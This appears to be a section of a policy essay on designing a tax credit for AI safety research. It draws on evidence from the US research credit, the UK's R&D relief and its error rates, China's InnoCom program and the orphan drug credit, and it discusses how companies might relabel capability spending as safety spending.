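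A credit for safety research above a set share of a company's research budget breaks down if the law uses last year's actual share, because the problem with the 1981 credit returns in a worse form. An extra dollar of safety research this year raises the share, which the law then applies to next year's larger budget. If *c* is the credit rate, *s* is the share, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is next year's research budget divided by this year's, an extra dollar of safety research earns the company roughly c(1 − s)[1 − g/(1+r)]. A company whose research budget doubles every year loses about 20 cents on the dollar, provided it earns the credit in both years. The faster its research budget grows, the more the credit discourages safety research.

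So the share would have to be fixed, perhaps at each company's level in a year before Congress began to discuss the law. As a rough illustration, a threshold set at Anthropic's 6% safety share of research computing would have been about $580 million for the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had raised its share to 7%, a 25% credit on spending above the threshold would have paid it about $24 million. The same credit on all its safety spending would have paid about $170 million.

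But a fixed share rewards companies that neglected safety in the past, since they start with the lowest thresholds. A company far below its threshold gets no incentive. Companies could also lower their thresholds by underreporting capability research, for example by booking a training run as a cost of serving customers. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1981 by treating related companies as a single taxpayer, so that they could not move research to whichever subsidiary had the lowest base. It is harder to stop a single company from moving costs between categories. Capability work relabeled as safety work would count twice, once as additional safety spending and again as a higher safety share.

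Even so, a fixed share is the only one of these bases that keeps most of the 25% incentive without paying for all the safety research a fast-growing company already does.

### How much research the credit has bought

Economists measure the response to a credit by its price elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1%. Bronwyn Hall's *R&D Tax Policy during the 1980s* (1993) used the published accounts of American manufacturers whose tax positions and past spending gave them different effective credit rates. Hall found an elasticity of about one, and perhaps more. The credit led to roughly $2 billion of extra research a year and cost the Treasury about $1 billion. This is a good result for a credit worth so little on an extra dollar of research. It may be partly because most of these companies grew slowly, so the base kept the windfall small.

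The credit's effect is hard to measure because companies' published accounts define research more broadly than section 41 does, and because a company's credit rate depends partly on its own spending. Nirupama Rao addressed both problems in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (2016) by using confidential tax returns from 1981 to 1991 and isolating the changes in research costs that came from changes in the law. She found that when the cost of research fell by 10%, the average company raised its ratio of research to sales by 19.8% in the short run, an elasticity of about two.

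Rao also found that companies responded largely by increasing the kinds of spending that qualified for the credit. They may have moved real work toward qualifying projects or relabeled existing work, and tax returns can't fully separate the two. A safety credit would achieve what its supporters want only if companies moved real work toward safety.

GAO's study did not estimate the elasticity itself. It used tax returns, including a panel of the largest claimants, to work out what companies gained from an extra dollar of research and what the credit cost. In 2005 the credit cut the cost of additional research by 6.4 to 7.3%. Whether that was worth the money depends on the elasticity:

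- At 0.5, each dollar of lost tax revenue bought about 80 cents of research.
- At 2, it bought about $3.

Hall's estimate of one would put the figure at roughly $1.50.

GAO also found that most claimants received substantial windfalls. Among companies subject to the half-of-spending minimum, more than half of the credit paid for research they would have done anyway. Even assuming the highest elasticity and the most generous effective rate, the credit accounted for less than 15% of their research. It could still have produced more than a dollar of research per dollar of credit, because the credit was only a small percentage of their spending.

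The simplified credit probably made matters worse. GAO applied its rules to the large companies' earlier returns and found that the average incentive would have fallen from 7.4–8.3% to 5.6–6.3%, while the cost to the government would have risen by 17–29%. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing the regular credit and requiring the simplified credit's base to be at least half of current spending. But Finley, Lusch and Cook later found in *The Effectiveness of the R&D Tax Credit* (2015) that the simplified credit increased research by more than it cost in lost tax revenue. The results differ partly because GAO compared incentives and costs without observing how companies responded.

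Researchers do not agree on how far to trust the high elasticities. An older review by the Congressional Research Service, which Tax Notes' *CRS Updates Report on Research Tax Credit* summarizes, found it unclear how strongly companies respond to the cost of research. For a 25% credit on all safety spending the range matters a lot:

| Elasticity | New research on a $100 million budget | Credit paid | New research per public dollar |
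|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $12.5 million | $28.1 million | 44 cents |
| 1 | $25 million | $31.3 million | 80 cents |
| 2 | $50 million | $37.5 million | $1.33 |

None of the American estimates comes from a subsidy this large. Most reflect small cuts in cost at established companies, many of them manufacturers, that could hire more engineers fairly easily. AI developers are short of chips and experienced safety researchers, so I would not rely on the bottom row. Relabeling could make even the middle row look better than it is.

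Audits give some idea of how often companies stretch the definition. IRS examiners who reviewed large companies' claims for 2000 to 2003 recommended cutting 16.5% to 27.1% of the total credit each year. Some of the disputes were honest disagreements about unclear rules. GAO thought the unclear rules weakened the incentive, because a company that doubts it will receive a credit has less reason to act on it.

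### What AI developers get now

In 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software development, in section 174A of the tax code. The new deduction replaced one spread over five years, starting at the middle of the first year. At a 5% interest rate, the old deduction was worth about $1.86 million to a profitable company spending $10 million on research, and the new one is worth $2.1 million, a difference of 2.4% of the spending.

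Companies seem to react to this kind of tax change. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (2024), Mary Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa estimated that the most research-intensive companies cut their research spending by about $12 billion in the first year of the 2022 rules.

A profitable developer that spends an extra dollar on qualifying research, whether on safety or capabilities, saves 21 cents through the deduction and about 6 cents more through the simplified credit. The company therefore pays about 73 cents.

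A company that owes no tax gets much less from the research credit. It can apply an ordinary credit to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for 20 years, and according to The Tax Adviser it can deduct whatever is left in the 21st. Small companies can instead use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll taxes, but PolicyRisk's *Internal Revenue Code* gives a size limit of $5 million in annual sales, which excludes every frontier developer. In 2005 companies could not immediately use 44% of the credits they earned.

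Several leading AI companies may be unable to use a credit immediately because they are losing money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had a net loss of $4.9 billion that year, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Google is highly profitable and could use a credit immediately.

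Anthropic's tax position is harder to determine. Its filing for a stock market listing shows an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Excluding stock pay and certain donations, it made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Neither figure is its taxable income. The revaluation of its notes probably does not reduce its tax, but stock pay does. The deduction for stock pay is usually based on the value of the shares when employees receive them, so a company whose share price has risen sharply can have a very large deduction in the year it goes public. Anthropic could therefore bring in billions of dollars in cash in 2026 and owe little federal income tax. It also told investors that it expects its losses to continue.

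Even after a company becomes profitable, old losses and credits delay its use of new credits. Past losses can offset at most 80% of a year's taxable income, and credits can offset roughly three-quarters of the remaining tax. Suppose a company with large past losses and unused credits earns $1 billion. It owes $42 million in tax on the remaining $200 million, and its oldest credits reduce that to about $10.5 million. It can use a safety credit earned that year only after it has used the older credits. If OpenAI's 2025 tax loss were as large as its operating loss, it would need about $26 billion of profit to use up that loss.

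At a 5% interest rate, a 25-cent credit that a company can use only after five years is worth about 20 cents today, and one it can use only after ten years is worth about 15 cents. At 10%, which is closer to what investors expect from a risky company, the ten-year credit is worth less than 10 cents. At that rate, a safety credit without a cash refund would give Google more than twice the incentive it would give a competitor that expected to wait ten years.

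## The United Kingdom's research relief: new research and false claims

The American research credit can be worth little for years to a company that owes no tax, but the United Kingdom's research relief pays such a company in cash. A company can also claim the British relief on every pound of qualifying research, not only on spending above a base amount. That makes it a useful test of a plain credit on all safety spending, although its rates are mostly below 25% and it covers research of every kind. It cost £8.0 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority.

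Economists have found that the relief led some companies to do much more research. HMRC's inspectors have found that, in the worst year, about a quarter of the money in the scheme for smaller companies went to claims that broke the rules. Both findings come mainly from smaller companies, so they are hard to apply to frontier developers.

### What the relief pays

Until 2024, companies with fewer than 500 employees, and with sales or assets under a set limit, had their own scheme that let them deduct more than they had spent. Up to March 2023, a company that spent £100 on research deducted £230 from its taxable income, and the extra £130 saved it £24.70 at the 19% tax rate. A company with no profits could give up the £230 loss for 14.5% of its value in cash, or £33.35. Larger companies got a 13% credit, worth £10.53 after tax for the same spending.

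The government then narrowed the gap between relief for smaller and larger companies. From April 2023, according to HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025), the extra deduction for smaller companies fell from 130% to 86% and their cash rate from 14.5% to 10%, while the credit for larger companies rose to 20%. The government merged the two schemes for accounting periods that begin in April 2024 or later, so nearly every company gets the 20% credit. Smaller companies that make a loss and put at least 30% of their spending into research can still get better terms. The merger also limited claims for work done abroad.

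| Relief on £100 of research, after tax | Up to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company with profits | £24.70 | £21.50 | £15.00 |
| Smaller company with losses | £33.35 | £18.60 | £16.20 |
| Smaller company with losses, mostly doing research | £33.35 | £26.97 | £26.97 |
| Larger company with profits | £10.53 | £15.00 | £15.00 |

The last two columns assume that profitable companies pay the 25% main rate. "Mostly doing research" is a loose label, because the threshold was 40% of spending for the middle column and is 30% now.

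Like the American credit, the relief treats all kinds of research alike. Google DeepMind, based in London, can claim as much for £100 spent on interpretability as for £100 spent on making a model better at writing code.

### Companies on either side of the size limit

In 2008 the government doubled the size limits of the smaller-company scheme to 500 employees and €86 million in assets. A company with assets just under €86 million could now get relief worth about 21p per pound spent on research, while one just over the limit got about 8p. Companies so close in size should be similar in other ways, so if those just under the limit do clearly more research, the relief is probably the cause.

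In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with confidential tax records. Companies just under the limit did more research and took out more patents than those just over it, and the difference lasted for up to seven years. By a cautious estimate, a 1% cut in the cost of research raised patenting by at least 2%. The patent counts allow for quality, so trivial patents alone would not have produced the result. Other companies working on similar technology also became more innovative, which is direct evidence of spillover.

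*Innovation output* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, raises the long-standing concern that firms relabel other spending as research. The patents matter here because relabeling alone would not produce inventions.

The size of the spending response is much less certain. In a 2016 draft, *Do tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, the same economists put the elasticity at about 2.6 and estimated that British companies would have done around 10% less research from 2006 to 2011 without the relief. They found no sign that companies had adjusted their assets to get under the threshold. According to *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025), the published version implies an elasticity of 4.1. In 2019, Irem Guceri and Li Liu estimated 1.6 for the same reform using a different method.

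For a relief worth 20 cents on the dollar, Appelt and colleagues calculate that an elasticity of 2 means about $1.70 of new research per dollar of lost tax, and an elasticity of 4 about $2.50. By either figure, the smaller-company scheme produced more new research than it cost in tax among companies near the limit. But Guceri found a substantially smaller response to the reform in a study that used a survey of companies' research instead of their tax returns. Appelt and colleagues point out that surveys typically don't record who claimed relief, so a study based on one averages in companies that never did. Relabeling would also produce a smaller response in surveys than in tax returns, since a company that pads its tax claim has no reason to pad its survey answers. The patent results suggest that relabeling is at most part of the explanation.

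The 2023 study also found that the large effects came from companies short of money. They had worthwhile projects but could not raise the funds, and the relief helped to pay for the work. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it is not in that position.

### Companies that already do a lot of research

Most of the relief's money goes to companies unlike those in the 2023 study. According to HMRC, large companies made 7% of the claims for 2023–24 but received £3.6 billion of the £7.6 billion in relief.

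The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has compared companies of different sizes by having national statisticians run the same analysis on their own confidential records. The OECD's *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023) reports how much research an extra unit of relief bought:

- 1.6 units from small companies
- 1.4 from medium-sized ones
- 0.4 from large ones

Size as such was not the reason. Smaller companies responded more because they were doing little research to begin with.

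Appelt and colleagues, who also worked on the OECD project, used records from 19 countries from 2000 to 2021 to separate the effects of company size and research intensity. Small and medium-sized companies with fairly low research intensity had an elasticity above 1.5. Companies that were both large and research-intensive had an elasticity of essentially zero. These companies made up 6% of those doing research but did over half of it. Across all 19 countries, each dollar of relief was associated with about 60 cents of new research.

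Their explanation is again access to money. Smaller companies increased their spending on researchers and materials much more than large ones did, but not their spending on machinery and buildings, which a lender can accept as collateral. Younger companies also responded strongly. A large company can usually pay for any project it thinks worthwhile, so relief on work it has already approved changes nothing. Large companies took longer to adjust, but their response was still much weaker in the long run.

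Frontier developers are large and research-intensive, so these results suggest that a credit on all their research would produce little new research for the money. Suppose a credit paid Anthropic $290 million a year, roughly 25% of what it spends on safety research. At the OECD's ratio for large companies, the credit would produce about $116 million of new research. If the near-zero elasticity applied, it would produce almost none.

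There are reasons not to take that literally. "Large" here starts at 250 employees, so the category includes modest-sized engineering firms as well as giants. The research-intensity measure describes groups of similar companies, not individual ones, and the OECD's network of countries did not include the United States. Frontier developers are also young, but youth seems to matter because investors are wary of young companies, and frontier developers have had little trouble attracting investors.

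The bigger limitation is that these studies measure a company's total research. A credit for safety research alone could work, as Arbel hopes, by shifting effort from capability work to safety without changing the total. If safety gets 6% of a company's research computing, shifting one more percentage point from capability work would raise safety computing by a sixth, but a study of the company's total spending would show no effect.

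The OECD found that tax relief raised experimental development, the work closest to a product, more than three times as much as it raised basic and applied research, and that the difference was widest among large companies. Interpretability and most alignment work are basic or applied research. A general relief therefore probably lowers the share of a company's R&D that goes to this kind of safety work, if it affects that share at all. A credit limited to safety research would avoid this, but it would subsidize a type of work that companies have been slow to expand when its cost fell.

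### Claims from companies that did no research

The British definition of research is stricter on paper than the American one. Under the government's guidelines, a project must seek an advance in a field of science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve. The advance must add to knowledge in the field, not only to the company's own knowledge. Work in the arts and social sciences does not count.

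Despite this, people still claimed the relief for ordinary business. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the invented example of a restaurant. An agent who knows little about the business asks a few questions and suggests that developing recipes is research. The claim brings in £4,000, of which the agent keeps £1,600. A year later, HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest.

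Claim agents like this one prepare applications for a fee, often a share of the payout, and HMRC does not regulate them. Around half of the smaller companies that claimed used a specialist in research claims. HMRC has run campaigns to warn the kinds of businesses that unscrupulous agents tend to approach, including care homes, childcare providers, personal trainers and pubs.

The cost of the reliefs rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23, and for years HMRC underestimated how much of this it was losing to error and fraud. It then began random enquiries, in which inspectors examine a representative sample of claims in detail. The first results, in July 2023, raised the estimated loss for 2020–21 from £336 million to £1.13 billion, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). The estimated rate of error and fraud in the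 smaller-company scheme rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

The table gives the latest estimates, as a share of the relief paid.

| Year | Smaller-company scheme | Credit scheme | Both | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1,127 million |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1,337 million |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759 million |
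| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | £442 million |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% | £475 million |

The true figure for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 11.1%, and HMRC does not regard the smaller-company scheme's last fall, from 14.7% to 11.1%, as statistically significant. The two projected rows are weaker evidence still, because they assume that errors still affect about 11% of the relief claimed by smaller companies and 1.3% of the relief claimed by large ones. The credit scheme's rate rises in 2025–26 because smaller companies, with their higher assumed error rate, have moved into it. HMRC will probably not have a measured rate for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts. At that pace, a ten-year safety credit of the kind Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would be more than four years old before Congress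 learned how much of the first year's money had been wrongly claimed.

Random enquiries into claims made in 2021–22 found that only 49% of smaller companies' claims were entirely correct. In 21% the company had done some qualifying research but claimed too much, and in 30% it had done none. Of the money claimed by hotels, restaurants and caterers, 91% was claimed wrongly. The share was 64% for companies claiming for the first time and 21% for companies that had claimed before.

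Using a specialist agent made a difference mainly for mid-sized claims. On spending between £100,000 and £250,000, 57% of the value claimed was wrong when the company used an agent and 11% when it did not. Above £500,000, the error rates were similar. Inspectors saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the cases, so most of the wrongly claimed money seems to have been due to carelessness, bad advice and wishful thinking, though fraud is also harder to establish.

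Relief generates the most research per pound at small companies, but most of the false claims also came from them. If a quarter of smaller companies' relief is wasted and the rest generates the OECD's estimate of £1.60 of research per pound, each pound of relief still brings in about £1.20 of research, compared with 40p at a large company with hardly any errors.

The 1.3% error rate for large companies is not a good forecast for a safety credit. HMRC based it on desk reviews of 106 claims, in which experienced caseworkers assessed whether its original risk checks had picked out the faulty ones. The UK relief covers research of every kind, so a big technology or drug company has plenty of real work to claim for and little need to invent any. Under a safety credit, disputes would be over which real research counts as safety research, and a frontier developer would have billions of dollars of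 capability work that did not qualify.

### What brought the error rate down

HMRC introduced most of its countermeasures between 2023 and 2024 and has not published separate estimates of their effects. Their timing still rules out some of them as causes of the improvement by 2023–24. For that year's estimate, HMRC sampled claims from smaller companies that it received between November 2023 and February 2024 and that covered accounting periods ending in 2022–23. The cut in the smaller-company rates applied to spending from April 2023, so these companies claimed at the old, higher rates. The rule on advance notice also came too late to affect them.

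Since August 2023, every claim has needed a form that describes the projects and names a responsible officer and any adviser. Before that, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. Inspectors found something wrong in 33% of the sampled claims, which came in after the change, compared with 51% two years earlier. However, the later sample had a higher proportion of large claims. HMRC believes the form helped, and the timing is consistent with that.

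The form also coincided with a sharp drop in small claims. The number of claims fell by 26% in 2023–24, to 46,950, while the research spending behind them fell by only 1%. Since 2021–22, claims have dropped by more than 70% in hospitality, retail and wholesale, real estate and education. Many of the companies that stopped claiming had presumably never done any research. Some probably had, but decided that a few thousand pounds was not worth the trouble or were put off by the lower rates that applied by then. The statistics don't show how many companies were in each group.

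HMRC had around 100 people checking research claims in 2020–21 and over 500 by 2024. In 2023–24 it opened checks on 17% of claims, up from 10% the year before, and identified £441 million wrongly claimed, a very good return on 500 salaries. But 23% of the checks led to no adjustment, and the average check took 246 days, so many honest companies spent months defending valid claims. Complaints doubled to 423, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it decided that year.

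The advisory firm Cooper Parry argues in *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25* that many valid claimants withdrew after being caught up in the enquiries. It sells help with such claims, so it has an interest in saying so. If it is right, the measured error rate may also be too high, because a company that gives up on a valid claim looks much the same as one whose claim was never valid.

For accounting periods from April 2023, a company that has not claimed recently must notify HMRC that it intends to claim within six months of the period's end. This makes it harder for agents to search old accounts for work they can label as research. Newcomers that miss the deadline lose the relief for that year. There is no evidence yet of the rule's effect on errors. First-time claims had been falling for four years before the rule could have had any effect, including a 41% drop in 2022–23.

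In more than 90% of claims with signs of fraud, the money went to a nominee's bank account. Since April 2024, HMRC has, with few exceptions, paid only the company that made the claim. This rule should cost honest companies almost nothing, and it seems the easiest of the measures to copy.

In May 2026 HMRC began a twelve-month advance assurance pilot, in which smaller companies can ask about complex or risky parts of a claim before submitting it. The service is free and voluntary, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. It is too early for results, but evidence from other countries suggests that checks before payment need not drive claimants away. Appelt and colleagues found no significant drop in the share of eligible companies that claimed where governments required them to register or get approval for projects first. That share was about 12 percentage points higher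 where an innovation agency or ministry helped to run the relief than where the tax authority ran it alone. These are correlations based on one year's information about how each country ran its scheme, so they deserve only modest weight.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits HMRC's accounts, has refused to give the research reliefs a clean opinion every year since 2019–20 because of the errors, and now doubts that pushing the error rate below 1% would be worth the cost. That doubt is reasonable for a scheme with tens of thousands of claimants. But a credit for frontier developers' safety research might have only a few dozen, so officials could read every claim before paying. HMRC already reviews every claim from its largest companies.

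## China's tax cut for high-technology firms: ordinary costs relabeled as research

Tax inspectors can usually tell when a business, such as a pub, has done no research. It is harder to catch a company that does real research but overstates how much, which is the more likely problem with AI developers. The best measurement of this kind of relabeling comes from China, where a tax break gave manufacturers a strong reason to exaggerate their research slightly.

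### Companies just above the threshold

China's InnoCom program cuts the corporate tax rate for companies that the government certifies as high-technology firms. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the program using the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. A certified company paid 15% on all its profits instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research, and that minimum depended on its size. It also needed enough graduates, research staff and high-tech products, and it had to pass a special audit.

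Suppose a company had sales of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 100 million, and research spending of 25 million, or 2.5% of sales. A company of that size had to spend 3% to qualify for the tax cut. Spending another 5 million yuan on research would cut its tax bill by more than 10 million. But the company could also relabel 5 million of office costs as research and save 10 million without doing any more research.

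Companies clustered just above the thresholds, and each size group clustered only at its own. Before 2008, when every company faced the same 5% threshold, they clustered at 5%. Large foreign-owned companies provide the clearest evidence that the tax cut was the cause. They already paid low rates before 2008, so they had little to gain from the program and did not cluster. After the government abolished their special rates, they began to cluster at 3%.

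To work out how much extra research this represented, Chen and colleagues estimated how research spending would have been distributed without the program. They fitted a smooth curve to the companies far from the thresholds and extended it across the range where companies seemed to respond. The third column of the table gives the difference between that curve and what companies in the range reported.

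| Annual sales | Research required, as a share of sales | Extra research reported in 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

The last column suggests that some of this reported research was other spending relabeled. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. If a company moves office costs into research, its reported research spending goes up and its other administrative costs go down by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in those other costs at each threshold, and no drop when they tested one size group at another group's threshold. They found no sign that companies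 understated their sales to reach the required share.

### How Chen and colleagues reached 24.2%

For large companies, the drop in administrative costs equals about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. That is close to the final estimate of relabeling, but the drop alone doesn't prove that companies relabeled costs. Companies chose whether to join the program, and those that joined may have had lower administrative costs anyway. Between 50 and 64% of the large companies that could have raised their research spending to the threshold stayed out.

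Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company chooses how much research to do and how much to report. Real research costs money but makes the company more productive. Relabeling saves the money, but the tax authority may catch and punish the company. The model sets the expected cost of relabeling at

*R*(e^(*ηs*) − 1)/*η*

where *R* is the research a company reports, *s* is the share of it that the company has relabeled, and *η* determines how quickly the cost rises. Companies in the model also differ in how hard they find it to expand their research and in what certification costs them.

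The economists simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted the model's five unknown quantities until the simulated companies resembled the large ones in the tax records on 13 measures, including the spread of research spending, the number of companies that stayed out, productivity on either side of the threshold, and the drop in administrative costs. That drop had the most influence on the estimate of *η*, which was about 6.8. At that value, exaggerating a little is fairly safe, but exaggerating more quickly becomes expensive. When relabeled spending makes up 10% of the research a company reports, the last yuan costs about twice as much to relabel as the first. At 24% it costs five times as much, and at 40% about 15 times.

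On this estimate, relabeled costs made up an average of 24.2% of the research spending reported by companies that raised their figures to join the program. The share was 4.3% for companies at the tenth percentile and 42.3% at the ninetieth. Companies that found it hardest to expand their real research relabeled the most.

Relabeled costs made up 24.2% of all the research spending these companies reported, but a much larger share of the increase. If a company reported exactly 3% of sales and had relabeled 24.2% of that, it spent 2.27% on real research. If its real research had grown by 16.4%, as at the median company, it would have started from about 1.95%. Its reported research would then have risen by 1.05 percentage points, of which 0.73 points were relabeled costs. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that about 70% of the apparent increase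 was not new research.

Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research raises a company's productivity, or output from the same inputs, by 9%, which is within the range of 2 to 17% from earlier studies. The program itself raised productivity by only about 0.8% for the average company in the affected range, partly because many companies there did not take part. Estimates based on reported research spending would understate the effect of Chinese research on productivity, because some of that spending was office costs.

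The estimate depends mostly on interpreting the drop in administrative costs as relabeling. Companies might instead have cut office spending to pay for research, or started to record genuine research that they had previously booked as office work. Chen and colleagues reran the model on the assumption that a quarter of the drop came from honest changes like these, and their other estimates barely changed. A much larger honest share would presumably mean less relabeling. But the method detects only costs that companies moved in response to the 3% threshold, so it would miss relabeling by a company that had always counted some of its product engineers as researchers.

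The formula for the cost of relabeling seems to matter less, since a different one gave a similar result. The estimate covers only large manufacturers, but they did more than 80% of the research.

### Whether a credit would have led to less relabeling

Chen and colleagues also simulated replacing the program with a 20% credit on research above what each company would have done anyway. They compared the tax revenue lost with the real research gained, so a lower figure is better:

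- The existing program scored about 2.5.
- The credit scored 0.15 if nobody relabeled.
- It scored 4.13 if companies relabeled 24% of what they reported.

The two policies performed equally when companies relabeled about 14% under the credit. Relabeling weakens the credit this much because companies were already doing about as much research as they found worthwhile. The credit therefore adds little real research, and most of the extra money goes to relabeled costs.

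But Chen and colleagues assumed the 24% figure for the credit rather than measuring it. They reasoned that every company can claim a credit, so auditors can't watch any of them closely, whereas certification lets auditors concentrate on fewer companies. This is a weak argument for a threshold in AI safety, where even a credit would have few claimants.

In another simulation, with the threshold at 6%, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points. A safety credit generous enough to move engineers from capability work to safety would therefore probably lead to more relabeling too.

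### Research grants spent on other things

Government research grants have a related problem, because a company can spend the money on something else. Boeing and Peters (2024), in *The Misuse of China's R&D Subsidies*, looked for this among 2,317 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2001 and 2011. They searched 85,480 subsidy payments for keywords that identified research grants, then compared each company's grants with its total research spending that year. If a company received 10 million yuan for research and spent only 4 million on research, it must have used at least 6 million for something else.

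By this test, 42% of grant recipients misused the money, and the misused money was 53% of the total. Most of these companies spent almost none of their grant on research. Some might have received the money in one year and spent it in another, so Boeing and Peters also compared each company's grants and research over the whole period. This reduced the share to 20%. Three other versions of the test gave between 38% and 45%. They also considered whether the companies had done the research but not reported it. If so, the supposedly misused money should have led to patents, and it did not.

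Boeing and Peters then estimated how much the misuse had weakened the policy. Research grew by 0.943 more, measured in logarithms, at companies that received a grant than at similar companies that never did. Receiving a grant raised the chance that a company used one for research by 41.3 percentage points. If misused grants had no effect on research, the whole difference came from the companies that used the money properly, and the effect on them was 0.943 divided by 0.413, or about 2.28. Those companies increased their research by more than the amount of the grant, while recipients as a whole increased theirs by less.

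The share of recipients misusing grants fell from 81% in 2001 to 18% in 2011, mostly after the government introduced tougher penalties in 2006. These included a three-year ban on applying for national projects, public notices and criminal investigations. The decline is good evidence that enforcement works, though China was changing its whole research policy at the time. Most of the grants required companies to contribute their own money, so matching alone did not prevent misuse.

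The same test would not work on a frontier developer. Anthropic's research budget is so large that it could spend a $100 million safety grant on anything and still report research spending far above $100 million. An official would have to check the safety work separately.

### What makes relabeling easy

Companies also relabel costs under the American credit. *Limits of tax regulation* (Laplante, Skaife and colleagues, 2019) concluded that companies take advantage of unclear rules to classify indirect costs as research. IRS examiners wanted to disallow a share of large companies' credits similar to the Chinese estimate, although some of those cases were honest disagreements.

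Relabeling was easy in China because research and office costs were in the same part of the accounts, so a company could move money between them without changing its total expenses or profit. Inventing costs was much harder because the tax authority kept records of invoices between companies and their suppliers. Work bought from outside contractors leaves a similar record, but only the employer knows how an employee spent the week, so wages are easier to relabel. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) found that eligible companies raised their research spending by 17% after Canada changed the eligibility rules for its research credit in 2004, and that spending on contractors responded more strongly than wages. If the increase had been mostly relabeling, wages would probably have responded more, so this is mildly reassuring.

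Safety and capability work are much more alike than research and office work are. An auditor who visited a Chinese factory could probably tell a payroll clerk from a chemist, but safety and capability engineers at a frontier developer have the same training, write similar code and run experiments on the same chips. Computing records can show who ran a job and how many chips it used, but not why. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably could honestly describe that as either safety or capability work.

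An AI company also has proportionally far more work that it could relabel than the Chinese manufacturers did. The median manufacturer's administrative costs were 5.8% of sales, about twice the 3% that large companies had to spend on research. Anthropic's capability research is about 16 times as large as its safety research, judging by its use of computing power. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $600 million on safety. If it relabeled $192 million of capability research as safety research, 24.2% of its reported safety research would be relabeled, the same share as at the average Chinese company. That is about 2% of its capability spending, and a 25% credit would pay it $48 million.

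Chinese companies gained nothing by relabeling more costs than they needed to reach the threshold. Under a credit on all safety spending, every relabeled dollar would bring in another 25 cents. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, companies would gain from relabeling both below and above that proposal's threshold.

Checking claims before payment would help less against this relabeling than it might have in Britain, where an official who read a restaurant's research claim could have rejected it before any money went out. The Chinese companies had to pass an audit to be certified, and about a quarter of the research spending they reported was still relabeled ordinary costs.

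Chen and colleagues could detect the relabeling because the Chinese government was not trying to reduce office costs, so a sudden drop in those costs at the threshold looked suspicious. Arbel argues that the purpose of a safety credit is to move engineers and chips from capability work to safety. If it succeeded, a company's capability spending would fall and its safety spending rise by about the same amount. The accounts would look the same if the company had only changed the labels, so auditors would have to examine the work itself.

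## The orphan drug credit: a subsidy for one category of research

The general American research credit, the British relief and China's tax cut for high-technology firms all pay for research of any kind. The United States also has a tax credit for only one category of research, the testing of drugs for rare diseases. A company has to convince government scientists that a project belongs in the category before its spending counts. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modeled their AI safety credit on it. Trials for rare diseases increased after Congress introduced the credit, but researchers still can't say how much of the increase it caused. Some companies also made common diseases look rare.

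### How the credit works

Testing a drug costs a company about as much for a disease that affects ten thousand people as for one that affects ten million, so it has little reason to work on rare diseases. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin 2006) cites a congressional survey that found only ten drugs marketed for rare diseases in the decade before 1983. Some companies left promising compounds untested because the trials would have cost too much compared with likely sales. People called these drugs orphans.

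The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials, which test a drug in people. It also offered grants and advice from the Food and Drug Administration. For seven years after the agency approved a drug, no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. According to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, this exclusivity covered only drugs without patents until Congress extended it to all orphan drugs in 1985.

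To qualify under the original Act, a company had to show that it could not expect to recover its costs from American sales. This came close to testing whether the company needed a subsidy, since a company that expects a profit will probably do the work anyway. But companies found it hard and expensive to prove, and *Orphans in the Market*, a history of the policy, describes most of them as still reluctant to invest. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, which counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The number of patients is a weaker guide to whether a company needs help, but a company can document it from medical studies.

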